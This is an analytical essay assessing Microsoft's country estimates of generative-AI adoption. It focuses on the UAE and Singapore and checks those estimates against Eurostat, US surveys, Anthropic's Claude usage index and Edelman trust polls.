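The January report also estimates the "market share" of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek at 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. Microsoft names Iran as another stronghold and estimates that usage in Africa is two to four times as high as in other regions. DeepSeek has few users in North America and Europe, and very few in Israel and South Korea, where Microsoft thinks people already have suitable alternatives.

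Microsoft attributes DeepSeek's popularity mainly to price and access. The chatbot is free and doesn't require a credit card, and American services face restrictions in several of the places where it is most popular. DeepSeek also released its model's weights, the numbers that a trained model consists of, under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. In Africa, Chinese companies such as Huawei promoted DeepSeek through partnerships and telecom services. Microsoft concludes that the next billion AI users may come from the Global South, and that open models can extend Chinese influence to places Western companies can't easily reach.

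Microsoft doesn't define its market shares for DeepSeek. If they are shares of AI users, DeepSeek's 89% share in China, where 16.3% of working-age people use AI, means that about 14.5% of working-age people there use DeepSeek. The same calculation gives 4.7% in Belarus, 3.4% in Russia and 3.0% in Cuba. If Microsoft calculated the shares from its usual list of services, which leaves out Doubao, the 89% is too high as a share of all chatbot use in China. Microsoft's coverage of Russia, Iran and parts of China is also limited.

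Countries where DeepSeek has a large market share can still rank low in AI use. In the January ranking, Belarus is 116th, Russia 119th and Cuba 143rd. A free chatbot might still make AI use grow faster, but the evidence is mixed. In the second half of 2025, AI use worldwide grew by 8% relative to its starting level. It grew by a little over 10% in Belarus and Iran, but only by 5% to 7% in China, Russia and Cuba. In the four groups of African countries with shared estimates, it grew by 6% to 11%.

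In the first quarter of 2026, use grew by 19% in Russia, 18% in Iran and 14% in Belarus, against 9% worldwide. China, where DeepSeek has by far its largest share, had the smallest rise of any country in the ranking, from 16.3% to 16.4%, and India overtook it. Free access to DeepSeek may have helped in countries that American companies don't serve well. But Microsoft doesn't publish DeepSeek's share for that quarter, so the growth in Russia or Iran could have come from other services.

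### The two leaders since early 2025

The UAE's lead over Singapore has grown more than tenfold over the four editions.

| Period | UAE | Singapore | UAE's lead in points | World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2025 | 59.4% | 58.6% | 0.8 | 15.1% |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 64.0% | 60.9% | 3.1 | 16.3% |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | 70.1% | 63.4% | 6.7 | 17.8% |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 73.3% | 64.3% | 9.0 | 18.8% |

The last row gives the UAE's share in the September edition as 73.3%, the figure in both Al Bayan and InfoQuest. The Chinese outlet IT之家 gives 70.1%, which was the UAE's share in the May edition, so it most likely copied the older figure by mistake. All three give Singapore's share as 64.3%.

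The rows are not evenly spaced in time, because the first two cover half-years and the last two cover quarters. The first two rows are six months apart, and the last two are three months apart. If each figure is an average over its period, the gap between the second half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 is four and a half months, measured between midpoints. If each figure describes the end of its period, that gap is three months. Microsoft's wording suggests the second reading in places. It gives the UAE's 64.0% as the share "at the end of 2025", and the May edition labels its map "March 2026". But Microsoft also defines a user as someone who used AI at any time during the period.

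The next table shows the average gain per month for each step, in percentage points, with both versions of the middle one.

| | First to second half of 2025 | To Jan–Mar 2026, if 4.5 months | To Jan–Mar 2026, if 3 months | To Apr–Jun 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 0.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Singapore | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| World | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

In both versions, growth in the UAE and Singapore sped up around the turn of the year and then slowed in the spring. Worldwide growth either slowed too or continued at the same pace. Worldwide growth per month was faster in the spring of 2026 than in 2025, even though the headline gain for the spring was only 1.0 points, compared with 1.2 and 1.5 points in the other two editions.

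The UAE's rise looks more exceptional by some measures than by others. From the first edition to the fourth, its share of AI users grew by 23% relative to its starting level, about the same as the world's 25%, so it stayed at 3.9 times the world's share. But the UAE started at 59.4% and the world at 15.1%, so the UAE had much less room to grow. The share of working-age people in the UAE who did not use AI fell from about 41% in early 2025 to about 27% a year later, a drop of a third. The share of non-users fell by a fifth in South Korea, 14% in Singapore and 4% worldwide.

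South Korea's share rose 14.7 points, from 25.9% to 40.6%, compared with 13.9 points for the UAE. It climbed from 25th place to 12th. Microsoft credits national policy, better Korean-language models and a craze for AI-generated images. Japan's share rose from 16.7% to 24.7%, and according to IT之家 it had the largest relative gain of any country in the September edition.

The order of the leading countries was stable in 2025, and the same 30 countries filled the top 30 places in both halves of the year. In January Microsoft took this stability as a sign of "how saturated the top of the list has become", but it is weak evidence of saturation, since countries can keep their places while AI use grows in all of them. More than half of working-age people in third-placed Norway still weren't using AI. The UAE, which should have been the closest to saturation, gained more than nine points in the next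 two quarters.

The word fits Singapore somewhat better. It gained 5.7 points over the four editions, compared with 6.7 for the United States, and its rise of 0.9 points in the spring of 2026 was slightly smaller than the world's. Ireland gained 8.2 points over the same period and France 8.7, and both passed Norway in the September edition, where only half a point separates the three. Singapore's lead over Norway has grown a little, from 13.3 points to 14.9, while its lead over Ireland has shrunk from 16.9 to 14.4. Ireland narrowed the gap by 0.6 points in the spring, and at that pace it would catch up with Singapore in about six years.

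## How the two countries' figures compare with other evidence

Foreigners make up a large share of the population in both the UAE and Singapore. In 2024 the United Nations estimated that about 8.2 million of the UAE's 11 million people were migrants, or roughly 75%, and older estimates were closer to 90%. Singapore's government counted 6.1 million people in June 2025, about 1.9 million of whom were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Most of these foreigners came to work, so about 80% of people in the UAE and 75% in Singapore are of working age, compared with 65% worldwide.

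Microsoft's AI user share covers only working-age people, so having few children and pensioners doesn't raise a country's rank. The mix of ages within the working-age population still matters. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) reports that 64% of people aged 16 to 24 in the European Union had used generative AI in the three months before a 2025 household survey. That figure fell steadily with age, to 7% among those aged 65 to 74. Foreign workers in the UAE are mostly in their twenties, thirties and forties, so the UAE should have a higher AI user share than a country like Norway even if people of each age used AI at the same rate in both.

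Education probably has the opposite effect. In the same survey, 49% of Europeans with a high level of education had used generative AI, compared with 26% of those with a medium level and 22% of those with little or none. The UAE's foreign residents include bankers and software engineers, but also builders, drivers, cleaners and domestic staff. Singapore has a smaller group of migrant labourers.

### How much AI the labourers would have to use

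The denominator includes these labourers, because Misra and colleagues take the working-age population from the World Bank, whose figures cover all residents regardless of nationality or legal status. If the labourers are much less likely to use AI than other residents, the share of other residents who use it must be above the national figure of 64%.

Suppose 22% of them use AI, the same share as among Europeans with the least education. That is also in line with Microsoft's estimates for people with internet access in the countries many of them come from, which in the first half of 2025 were 14% in Bangladesh, 17% in Egypt, 20% in India and the Philippines, 22% in Nepal and 33% in Pakistan. The table shows what share of all other working-age people would then have to use AI.

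| Labourers as a share of working-age people | For Singapore's 60.9% | For the UAE's 64.0% | For the UAE's 73.3% (September edition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 69% | 79% |
| 20% | 71% | 75% | 86% |
| 30% | 78% | 82% | 95% |
| 40% | 87% | 92% | Impossible |

The January figures are high but possible. The September figure for the UAE is harder to believe. If a third of working-age residents were labourers who didn't use AI, about 99% of the rest would have to use it to reach that figure.

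Labourers may use AI at a much higher rate than 22%. They are younger than the average European with little schooling, nearly all have smartphones, and a free chatbot that translates and writes letters is useful to somebody who works in a foreign language. If half of them used AI, the other two thirds of the population would need a rate of 85% for the overall rate to reach 73.3%. That is still very high, but conceivable among young professionals in Dubai.

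### Several computers for some, none for others

The technical paper's adjustment for people without computers works less well where some people own several machines and others own none.

In a hypothetical group of 100 working-age people, 60 office workers have 90 computers between them and 40 labourers have none, which averages 0.9 computers per person. On the invented scale used earlier to explain the method, that average gives a device factor of 0.95, so the formula treats 95 people as having a computer when only 60 do.

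If 40% of the computer owners use AI on their computers, the true desktop share is 24%, but the formula produces 38%. Adjusting that 38% for phones, assuming equal phone and desktop traffic, gives an AI user share of about 62%. Adjusting the correct 24% the same way gives 42%.

Rescaling the device ratio doesn't correct this error, because the number of people who own the devices is still unknown. Professionals in Norway also have a laptop at work and another at home, so the error affects more than the two leaders. It should be worse in countries where many people have no computer and many others have several, and the UAE fits that description better than any country in Europe.

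The phone adjustment may add to the problem. Labourers who watch videos and read news on their phones raise the country's mobile traffic relative to its desktop traffic, which raises the formula's estimate of AI users even if the labourers never use a chatbot.

The population figure is also uncertain. In 2024, the United Nations raised its estimate of the UAE's 2023 population from about 9.5 million to about 10.6 million. The World Bank relies largely on these estimates, and Misra and colleagues don't say which version they used. If the number of computers stayed the same, a population 12% larger would lower the desktop share in the earlier example from 40% to about 36%, and the final figure from 64% to about 59%.

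### Visitors and VPNs

Dubai and Singapore each receive more than 15 million visitors a year, or well over a million a month. If a fifth of Singapore's visitors brought a Windows laptop or tablet that went online there, they would add about 250,000 active devices in a typical month, or between five and six for every 100 of Singapore's roughly 4.5 million working-age people.

The 90-minute filter would remove many short-stay visitors from the calculation of how many people use AI. But Misra and colleagues describe no such filter for the device count, so visitors could still make residents appear to have more devices than they do. Visitors who pass the filter are more likely to be business travellers, who may use AI more than residents. These effects arise only if Microsoft assigns a device to the country where it is at the time.

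A virtual private network, or VPN, sends a person's internet traffic through another server, often in another country, which can badly distort figures for small places. In Anthropic's country data on its chatbot Claude from around the start of 2026, the Seychelles had a usage index many times that of any similar country, and VPN traffic is the most likely reason.

Foreigners who use servers in Singapore could raise its figure in the same way, but VPN use could lower the UAE's. The UAE restricts many internet calling services, and residents use VPNs to get around the restrictions. If Microsoft locates people by network address, a person in Dubai who connects through London counts towards Britain's figure.

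The table lists these problems and what the technical paper does about them.

| Possible problem | Likely effect on the estimate | Treatment in the technical paper |
|---|---|---|
| People without a computer | Too high if their neighbours own several | Scales by devices per person |
| Several devices per person | Too high | Rescales the ratio but doesn't count owners |
| Phone-only workers who use AI less than others | Too high | Assumes similar behaviour; untested |
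| Visitors' devices | Probably too high | Untested |
| Foreigners using local VPN servers | Too high | Untested |
| Residents using foreign VPN servers | Too low | Untested |
| Population figures that are too small | Too high | Untested |

Most of the entries point upwards, but the list gives no total, because nobody outside Microsoft can estimate how large each effect is.

### Claude use per person

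Anthropic's usage index also compares countries. It divides a country's share of all Claude use by its share of the working-age population, so a country with 1% of that population and 4% of the use scores 4.

Anthropic gave Singapore a score of 4.6 on this measure in a September 2025 report that covered more than 150 countries. Canada scored 2.9, and Indonesia, India and Nigeria scored less than 0.4 each. Only Israel ranked above Singapore, and Australia, New Zealand and South Korea completed the top five, according to Anthropic's page on the geography of Claude use. The order at the top was similar in January 2026, when Israel scored 4.90, Singapore 4.19 and the United States 3.69, according to the blog post *Claude AI Usage by Country* (2026).

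By the summer, Australia had moved into first place in Claude use per capita. Tarre (2026) reported in *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* that Australians used Claude more than six times as much as their population would predict. Ang (2026) reported in *Anthropic will open its Singapore office in October* that Singapore ranked second of 121 countries.

Australia rose abruptly. In a February 2026 sample, Anthropic had given it a score of 4.1, which put it seventh, behind Singapore, Israel, Luxembourg, Switzerland, the United States and Canada. Part of the rise may come from a change in how Anthropic collects its data. Earlier reports used samples from a single week, while the June 2026 report drew on conversations from every day (Anthropic, 2026). Singapore stayed near the top under both methods, which makes its result more convincing.

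The UAE is missing from all these lists, which covered the top five countries in 2025 and the top seven in February 2026. Australians, Canadians and Americans of working age therefore all used Claude more per person than people in the UAE did. In the same quarter, Microsoft estimated that 70.1% of working-age people in the UAE used AI, compared with 39.5% in Australia, 37.3% in Canada and 31.3% in the United States.

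Both results can be right, because Anthropic measures how much people use Claude, while Microsoft estimates how many people use any of 19 services. A programmer who works with Claude all day adds far more to Anthropic's index than someone who asks Claude for a recipe, which may be one reason Israel, with its large software industry, scores so high. For both results to be right, the average AI user in the UAE would have to use Claude less than 56% as much as the average AI user in Australia, and less than 45% as much as the average AI user in the United States. That could easily happen if people in the UAE prefer ChatGPT or Copilot, or use AI for shorter tasks.

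Data on Claude use support a high position for Singapore but not the UAE's first place. They also show a much smaller lead for Singapore over the United States than Microsoft's figures do. Microsoft's estimate for Singapore in the second half of 2025 was 2.2 times the American one, while Singapore's Claude score in January 2026 was only 1.1 times the American score.

### ChatGPT and the wider AI indexes

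ChatGPT would be a better test because many more people use it. In October 2024, while announcing a new office in Singapore, OpenAI said the country had one of the highest rates of ChatGPT use per person in the world. Anthropic described Singapore in nearly the same terms when it announced an office there in September 2026. Companies have a reason to flatter a country in such announcements, though the published index supports Anthropic's statement.

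OpenAI has also said that South Korea has more paying ChatGPT subscribers than any country except the United States, and Microsoft cites this in its January report. Subscriber totals don't show whether the UAE and Singapore are ranked correctly, because a larger country can have more subscribers than either even if a much smaller share of its people pay.

*Who on Earth Is Using Generative AI?* (2024), by Yan Liu and He Wang of the World Bank, ranks economies by ChatGPT traffic per internet user, using estimates of website visits from the analytics company Semrush. Very small economies, including Brunei, Suriname, and St Kitts and Nevis, ranked highest.

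Misra and colleagues compare this ranking with their own. They report "general alignment" for several countries with high use, naming Singapore, the United States and Canada. They attribute the odd results at the top to a few very active users or to the difficulty of measuring traffic in tiny populations. That seems reasonable, since a few hundred frequent users can generate many visits relative to the small population of St Kitts.

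The agreement on Singapore is useful because Liu and Wang's data came from neither Microsoft nor Anthropic. The agreement on the United States is puzzling, because Microsoft's researchers rank the country 23rd in the same paper and call it "underperforming" for its income. A high American position in the World Bank's ranking looks more like a disagreement. Microsoft's researchers don't mention the UAE in this comparison. Visits per internet user also measure something different from the share of people who use AI, since a hundred visits could come from one person or from a hundred.

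As another check, Misra and colleagues point out that the UAE, Singapore, France, Ireland and Norway all rank in the top 20 of several well-known AI indexes, including Oxford Insights' ranking of government readiness for AI and Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool. This is weak evidence for the two countries' usage figures, because those indexes cover things like government strategy, research and investment, and a country can do well on all three while few of its people use a chatbot. Stanford's index also covers only 36 countries, so more than half of them are in its top 20.

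### Microsoft and Eurostat in the same countries

Eurostat's survey allows a direct test of Microsoft's method in Europe, though it doesn't include the UAE or Singapore. Around 330,000 people aged 16 to 74 in the EU took part in 2025, in person, by telephone or online, according to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026). Participants reported whether they had used tools such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Midjourney to create text, images, code or videos in the previous three months.

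This is close to what Microsoft tries to estimate. Both measures count people who used AI at least once in a recent period, so a difference between "ever used" and "uses regularly" can't explain much of the gap. Most EU countries carry out the survey between April and June, so Microsoft's estimate for the first half of 2025 is the fairest comparison.

The Eurostat figures in the table come from Eurostat itself, The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) and Yanatma's Euronews article *ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and others* (2025). The last column is Microsoft's estimate for the first half of 2025 minus Eurostat's figure.

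| Country | Eurostat, 2025 | Microsoft, Jan–Jun 2025 | Microsoft, Jul–Dec 2025 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | 56% | 45.3% | 46.4% | −11 |
| Denmark | 48% | 26.6% | 28.7% | −22 |
| Finland | 46% | 25.6% | 27.3% | −20 |
| Ireland | 45% | 41.7% | 44.6% | −3 |
| Netherlands | 45% | 36.3% | 38.9% | −9 |
| Greece | 44% | 17.7% | 19.1% | −26 |
| Spain | 38% | 39.7% | 41.8% | +2 |
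| France | 37% | 40.9% | 44.0% | +4 |
| Germany | 32% | 26.5% | 28.6% | −5 |
| Poland | 23% | 26.4% | 28.5% | +3 |
| Bulgaria | 23% | 25.4% | 27.3% | +3 |
| Italy | 20% | 25.8% | 27.8% | +6 |

Norway is first in both columns, and Microsoft's figures are within four points of Eurostat's survey results for Ireland, Spain and France. The gaps are much larger for Denmark, Finland and Greece. Eurostat found that Danes were more than twice as likely as Italians to use generative AI, while Microsoft put the two countries less than a point apart. Microsoft also put France 14 points above Denmark, but Eurostat put France 11 points below.

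Eurostat and Yanatma give figures for 19 countries that are also in Microsoft's ranking. Microsoft's estimate is lower than the survey figure in 13 of them, and the average difference, ignoring direction, is about eight points. The rank correlation is about 0.65, on a scale where 1 means that two lists have the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated. So Microsoft's ranking is informative about which countries use AI more. The true agreement across Europe is probably weaker, because Yanatma mostly names countries near the top and bottom of the survey, which are easier to put in the right order than countries in the middle.

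Surveys have faults as well. People forget, and someone who asks a chatbot factual questions may answer that they haven't used it to "create content". Some national results also look strange. Only 1.3% of Hungarians used AI for work, according to Euronews (2026), and Yanatma reports that only 1% used it for formal education. Yet Hungary's overall rate was between 25% and 40%. Hungarians may use AI almost entirely for private purposes, but a difference in how the country handled the follow-up questions seems more likely.

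### Why Denmark and Italy look alike

Microsoft's estimates for Denmark, Germany, Poland, Italy, Finland and Bulgaria in the first half of 2025 all fall between 25.4% and 26.7%. In Eurostat's survey, the same six countries range from 20% to 48%.

Microsoft's treatment of countries where few people share their data could produce this pattern. Microsoft blends these countries' figures with the world average, which pulls high figures down and low ones up. Its estimates are well below the survey's in Denmark and Finland and slightly above them in Poland, Bulgaria and Italy, which is consistent with blending. This explanation remains a guess without the opt-in rates. Taiwan and the United States also have estimates of about 26%, and there is no reason to think that most of their users refuse to share data.

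Phone use is another possible explanation. In Greece, 41% of people used generative AI for personal reasons and only 16% for work, according to Yanatma. Personal use is more likely to happen on a phone, where Microsoft can't observe it. Microsoft's estimate for all AI use in Greece was 17.7%, close to the survey's figure for work alone.

The same is true in several other countries. The survey found that 27.2% of Danes, 25.1% of Finns and 34.4% of the Swiss used AI for work, according to Euronews. Microsoft's estimates for all AI use were 26.6%, 25.6% and 32.4%. In Norway and the Netherlands, however, Microsoft's estimates were about ten percentage points above the survey's figures for work use. The phone adjustment seems to add roughly the right number of people in some countries and far too few in others.

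The age groups also differ, and matching them would make Microsoft's shortfall larger. Eurostat includes people aged 65 to 74, who rarely use AI, and Microsoft's denominator excludes them. If they make up 15% of the people Eurostat covers, removing them would raise the EU's figure from 33% to about 37%. Microsoft's small excess in France and Spain would become a small shortfall, but its estimate for Italy would still be too high.

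### Surveys in the United States

American surveys also produce higher figures than Microsoft's. The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 online since 2024. They explain what generative AI is, give examples, and ask people whether they use it at work or elsewhere. Nearly 40% said they used it in the second half of 2024, and about 55% did in August 2025. Microsoft's estimates for the United States were 26.3% for the first half of 2025 and 28.3% for the second, about half the survey's August figure.

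Misra and colleagues cite an early version of this research when they describe how fast generative AI has spread, but they don't compare its results with their own.

People who answer online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than other people, and weighting the answers by age and education may not fully correct for that. But this bias is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 25 points. The survey covers AI on every kind of device, including phones, and AI built into other software, while Microsoft looks for visits to named services.

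The Pew Research Center's results look closer to Microsoft's, mostly because Pew asked a different question. In early 2025, it found that 34% of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. That figure is higher than one for recent use would be because it counts people who tried ChatGPT once and never returned, but including pensioners and leaving out all other chatbots lowers it.

A figure for regular use would be lower still. Bick and colleagues found in 2024 that just under a quarter of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and roughly one in ten used it every working day. Estimates that half of Americans use AI and that a tenth do may therefore both be accurate if they count different frequencies of use.

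### How far other evidence supports the ranking

The errors in Microsoft's estimates vary too much between countries for the size of the UAE's and Singapore's leads to be reliable. In the January ranking, the UAE was 17.6 points ahead of Norway, and Singapore was 14.5 points ahead of Norway. Both leads are smaller than the differences between Microsoft's estimates and the survey for Denmark (22 points) and Greece (26 points).

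Norway may be much closer to Singapore and the UAE than it seems. Without people aged 65 to 74, its Eurostat figure would be somewhere between 60% and 63%, about the same as Microsoft's January figures for the other two. The 14-point gap is therefore doubtful, though the three countries aren't necessarily level, because a survey in the UAE or Singapore might also come out higher than Microsoft's estimate.

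Finding the actual share of people who use AI would require a survey like Eurostat's in each country. In the UAE, it would have to include workers in shared accommodation as well as people in offices, and interview them in Hindi, Urdu, Bengali and other languages besides Arabic and English. An online panel in English would mostly reach people who already use AI, so its result could easily match or exceed Microsoft's 64% and still be wrong for the population as a whole.

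No independent evidence supports ranking the UAE above Singapore. Singapore is ahead in Claude use, though that measure compares how heavily people use one product. In Microsoft's January ranking, the UAE led by only 3.1 points. Its nine-point lead in the September edition is larger, but the UAE's figure in that edition is also the hardest to reconcile with the make-up of its population.

Singapore's place among the countries with the highest AI use is better supported than the UAE's, since both the Claude figures and the World Bank's traffic data agree with it. The evidence for the UAE is mainly Microsoft's estimate, which would have to be much too high for the country to fall out of the leading group. If Microsoft had overstated the UAE's January figure by 22 points, as much as it seems to have understated Denmark's, the true share would be 42%, still slightly above Microsoft's figure for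 sixth-placed Spain. The largest overstatement among the 19 European countries was only six points. But none of those countries has a workforce like the UAE's, so Microsoft's error for the UAE could be larger than any found in the European comparison.

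## Income, internet access, jobs and trust in AI

People in rich countries use generative AI more than people in poor ones, so wealth might explain why the UAE and Singapore come first. Misra and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.83 between countries' AI user share and their gross domestic product (GDP) per head.

Spearman's statistic measures how closely two rankings agree. Rank *n* countries by income and again by AI use, and let *d* be the difference between a country's two ranks. Then:

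correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of all *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

The correlation is 1 if both rankings have the same order, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For example, five countries ranked by income are Norway, the United States, the UAE, Poland and India. Their order by AI use in early 2025 is the UAE, Norway, Poland, the United States and India. Norway moves one place, the United States two, the UAE two, Poland one and India none. The squares of these moves add up to 10, so the correlation is 1 − 60 ÷ 120, or 0.5.

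The worldwide correlation of 0.83 is strong, but part of it comes from Microsoft's own formula. The device factor lowers the estimate for countries with few computers, which are mostly poor. These countries would get low AI user shares even if their computer owners used AI as much as Norwegians do.

### Little effect among rich countries

The correlation disappears among rich countries. It is −0.04 for the 20 countries in the paper's data with a GDP per head above $40,000. Misra and colleagues describe this as a levelling-off, with AI use between 25% and 45% in most rich countries, and call the UAE and Singapore outliers.

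The UAE's GDP per head is $49,041, almost the same as the United Kingdom's. Its AI user share was 59.4%, compared with an average of 33% in ten other countries with GDP per head between $44,000 and $57,000. Singapore's GDP per head is $84,734, and its AI user share was 58.6%, compared with an average of 36% in Ireland, Norway, Qatar, Switzerland and the United States, which have similar incomes. Income can therefore explain why both countries rank well above India or Brazil, but not why their shares are more than 20 points above the averages for similarly rich countries.

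These incomes are at market exchange rates. Adjusting for local prices would raise the UAE to roughly Denmark's level, but Denmark's AI user share was only 26.6%.

Dividing the UAE's 2023 GDP of a little over $500 billion by its income figure of $49,041 per person gives a population of more than 10 million. The researchers therefore probably used the United Nations' revised population estimate, so an outdated count is unlikely to have inflated the UAE's AI user share.

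### Internet access and computers

Misra and colleagues also give AI use as a share of people with internet access. Comparing this share with the main figure shows how many people in each country are online.

| Country | GDP per head | People online | AI user share, Jan–Jun 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | $49,041 | 100% | 59.4% |
| Singapore | $84,734 | 95% | 58.6% |
| Norway | $87,925 | 99% | 45.3% |
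| United Kingdom | $49,464 | 97% | 36.4% |
| Qatar | $80,196 | 100% | 35.7% |
| Switzerland | $99,565 | 98% | 32.4% |
| Denmark | $68,454 | 100% | 26.6% |
| Kuwait | $33,730 | 100% | 17.7% |

Differences in internet access don't appear to explain why the UAE and Singapore lead the ranking. The share of people online is as high in Kuwait and Denmark as in the UAE, and slightly lower in Singapore than in any other country in the table.

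Internet access matters far more in poor countries. In the 15 economies with the lowest internet access, between 27% and 61% of people are online. Their AI user shares average 9%, compared with 17% for all 111 countries with their own estimates. Among people with internet access, the share is higher in the 15 economies (23%) than elsewhere (20%).

For much of 2025, Ookla, a company that tests internet speeds, ranked the UAE first in the world for mobile downloads, at more than 500 megabits per second, and Singapore first for fixed broadband. Qatar and Kuwait came just behind the UAE in mobile speed. Speed helps with generating images and video, but a 500-word chatbot answer is only about three kilobytes of text, which loads quickly on almost any connection.

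Computer ownership directly raises Microsoft's estimate of AI use through the device factor. About nine in ten resident households in Singapore have a computer. Household figures are less informative for the UAE, where many workers live in company dormitories. Norway and Switzerland are probably also near the top for devices, so computers could explain much of the UAE and Singapore's lead only if Microsoft left the factor uncapped.

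### Office jobs, education and English

A country with more office jobs should have more computer users who visit AI sites. *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), a poll by the American public-relations firm Edelman, covered Brazil, China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. On average, 55% of employees in technology and 43% in finance embraced the growing use of AI at work, compared with 23% in food and drink and 20% in transport. About 63% of managers used AI in their job at least weekly, compared with 25% of other employees.

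More than 60% of Singapore's employed citizens and permanent residents are professionals, managers, executives or technicians, according to the Ministry of Manpower. With temporary foreign workers included, the share would be roughly half, about the same as in Norway, because most of those workers do manual or domestic work. The UAE's share is probably lower because so many of its migrants work in construction, transport and private homes.

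Even a large difference in the share of office workers would have a modest effect on a country's AI use. If 60% of office workers and 25% of everyone else used AI, ten extra office workers per 100 people would raise the national figure by 3.5 percentage points. Singapore was 13.3 points ahead of Norway in early 2025. At those rates, it would need 38 more office workers per 100 people than Norway to explain the gap.

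The same goes for education. Eurostat's survey found that use was 23 points higher among Europeans with a high level of education than among those with a medium level, so ten more graduates per 100 people would add only about 2.3 points. About a third of Singapore's residents aged 25 and over had a university degree at the 2020 census. Its 15-year-olds came first in mathematics, reading and science in the OECD's 2022 school tests, while the UAE's were below the OECD average in all three. But the UAE's school results are a poor guide to its workforce, since most of its workers went to school abroad.

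English should make chatbots more useful, because most of them learned from more text in English than in any other language. It is the main language at home for nearly half of Singapore's residents and the language of its schools. In the UAE it is the common language of an international workforce, although Arabic is the official language. But speaking English isn't enough to bring a country's AI use to 60%, since use in early 2025 was only 26.3% in the United States, 36.4% in the United Kingdom and 41.7% in Ireland.

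Jobs, education and English may add up to several points together, especially in Singapore, since graduates and office jobs cluster in cities.

### Trust in AI

In its section on the UAE, Microsoft emphasizes trust in AI, which it credits to government programmes. It cites Edelman's 2025 Trust Barometer, an annual survey in which about 67% of people in the UAE trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States.

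For *Trust and the Crisis of Grievance* (2025), Edelman surveyed more than 33,000 people online in 28 countries in October and November 2024, with at least 1,150 in each. Half of them, or just under 600 in a typical country, answered the question "How much do you trust the below technology?" about AI on a nine-point scale. Edelman counts answers of 6 to 9 as trust. The question was about AI in general and didn't mention chatbots. For this half of the sample, the margin of error for one country is about five percentage points at the 99% confidence level that Edelman uses.

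Microsoft's comparison of the UAE with the United States suggests that people use AI more in countries where they trust it more, but other pairs of countries suggest the opposite. Axios's *Trust in AI is much higher in China than in the U.S.*, a news story about the same survey, lists the countries with the highest and lowest trust among the 28 surveyed. Trust was highest in India (77%), Nigeria (76%), Thailand (73%) and China (72%), where Microsoft's AI user shares for early 2025 average 12%. It was lowest in Ireland (24%), which was fourth in Microsoft's ranking, followed by Australia, the United Kingdom, Germany, the Netherlands and Canada. The AI user shares of those six countries average 35%.

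Income explains much of this pattern, since the four trusting countries are poorer. But trust can't account for the whole gap between the UAE and the United States either. Let *a* be the share of trusting people who use AI, and *b* the share of everyone else who does. If both shares were the same in the two countries, then:

UAE: 0.67*a* + 0.33*b* = 59.4%

United States: 0.32*a* + 0.68*b* = 26.3%

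Trust alone could explain the 33-point gap between the two countries only if about 91% of people who trust AI used it and −4% of other people did, which is impossible. If trusting people were 30 points more likely than others to use AI, which seems more realistic, trust would account for 10 or 11 of those points.

The UAE's 67% trust in AI may also reflect attitudes to institutions as much as attitudes to AI. In the same 2025 survey, trust in business, government, the media and non-governmental organisations averaged 72% in the UAE, slightly higher than trust in AI, and 47% in the United States. Some of that 25-point gap may come from UAE respondents giving favourable answers out of habit, or from caution about criticising the authorities.

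### Singapore and the 2026 surveys

Singapore's figure for trust in AI in Edelman's 2025 survey was somewhere between 32% and 72%, because it was not among the four countries that trusted AI most or the seven that trusted it least. The survey also found that the share of people there who embraced the growing use of AI had fallen significantly. A few months later, Microsoft estimated that 58.6% of working-age people in Singapore used AI.

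Over the next year, average trust in institutions rose from 72% to 80% in the UAE and slipped from 65% to 64% in Singapore, according to Edelman's *Trust Amid Insularity* (2026), which draws on interviews with 1,202 people in the UAE and 1,200 in Singapore in October and November 2025. About 63% of people in the UAE thought the next generation would be better off, compared with 31% in Singapore. Singapore's figures therefore only weakly support the idea that the two leading countries share a trusting, optimistic public.

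A separate 2026 Edelman survey on health comes closer to measuring use. In the UAE, 59% of respondents used AI to manage their health, compared with an average of 35% across 16 countries, according to Gulf Today's *UAE residents have deep faith in nation's doctors, healthcare facilities* (2026).

Other surveys are more favourable to Singapore, though the answers depend on whom or what people are asked to trust. Campaign Asia's *Singapore's AI optimism highest globally but AI-powered customer service is failing* reports a survey by the software company Qualtrics that included 1,500 consumers there. About 68% believed AI would bring benefits, but only 40% trusted companies to use it responsibly. *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025), from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, found that residents trusted their own government, universities and military to oversee AI but had little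 confidence in the United States or China. Most of the chatbots on Microsoft's list come from those two countries, so this distrust evidently doesn't stop people from using them.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a University of Melbourne study with the accounting firm KPMG, is the widest comparison, covering more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. It classes the UAE as an emerging economy and Singapore as an advanced one, and lists both among the countries with high trust and use for their group. The others listed include Norway, Switzerland and Israel, but also Saudi Arabia, Egypt, India and Nigeria, so a country with high trust can be almost anywhere in Microsoft's ranking.

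### Whom online surveys miss

Online surveys probably reach few of the low-paid migrants who make up much of the UAE's workforce. Edelman sets quotas for age, gender and region, and in the UAE also for nationality, which prevents a sample made up mostly of Emiratis or Europeans. But an Indian accountant counts towards the quota for Indians just as an Indian scaffolder does. The interviews also take 30 minutes, according to Edelman's page on the UAE (2026), and construction workers have less time for them than office workers.

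In Edelman's 2026 survey, poorer respondents trusted institutions less. Average trust in the UAE was 86% among the quarter of respondents with the highest incomes and 66% among the quarter with the lowest. In Singapore it was 71% and 55%. Edelman forms these groups from the people who responded, so even the lowest quarter in the UAE may include few labourers. The 2025 survey found a smaller income gap in trust in AI, 55% to 44% across all countries.

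If a third of adults in the UAE were labourers whom the survey missed, and their trust in AI were 20 points lower than everyone else's, the true national figure would be about 60% instead of 67%. That would still be far above the 32% in the United States.

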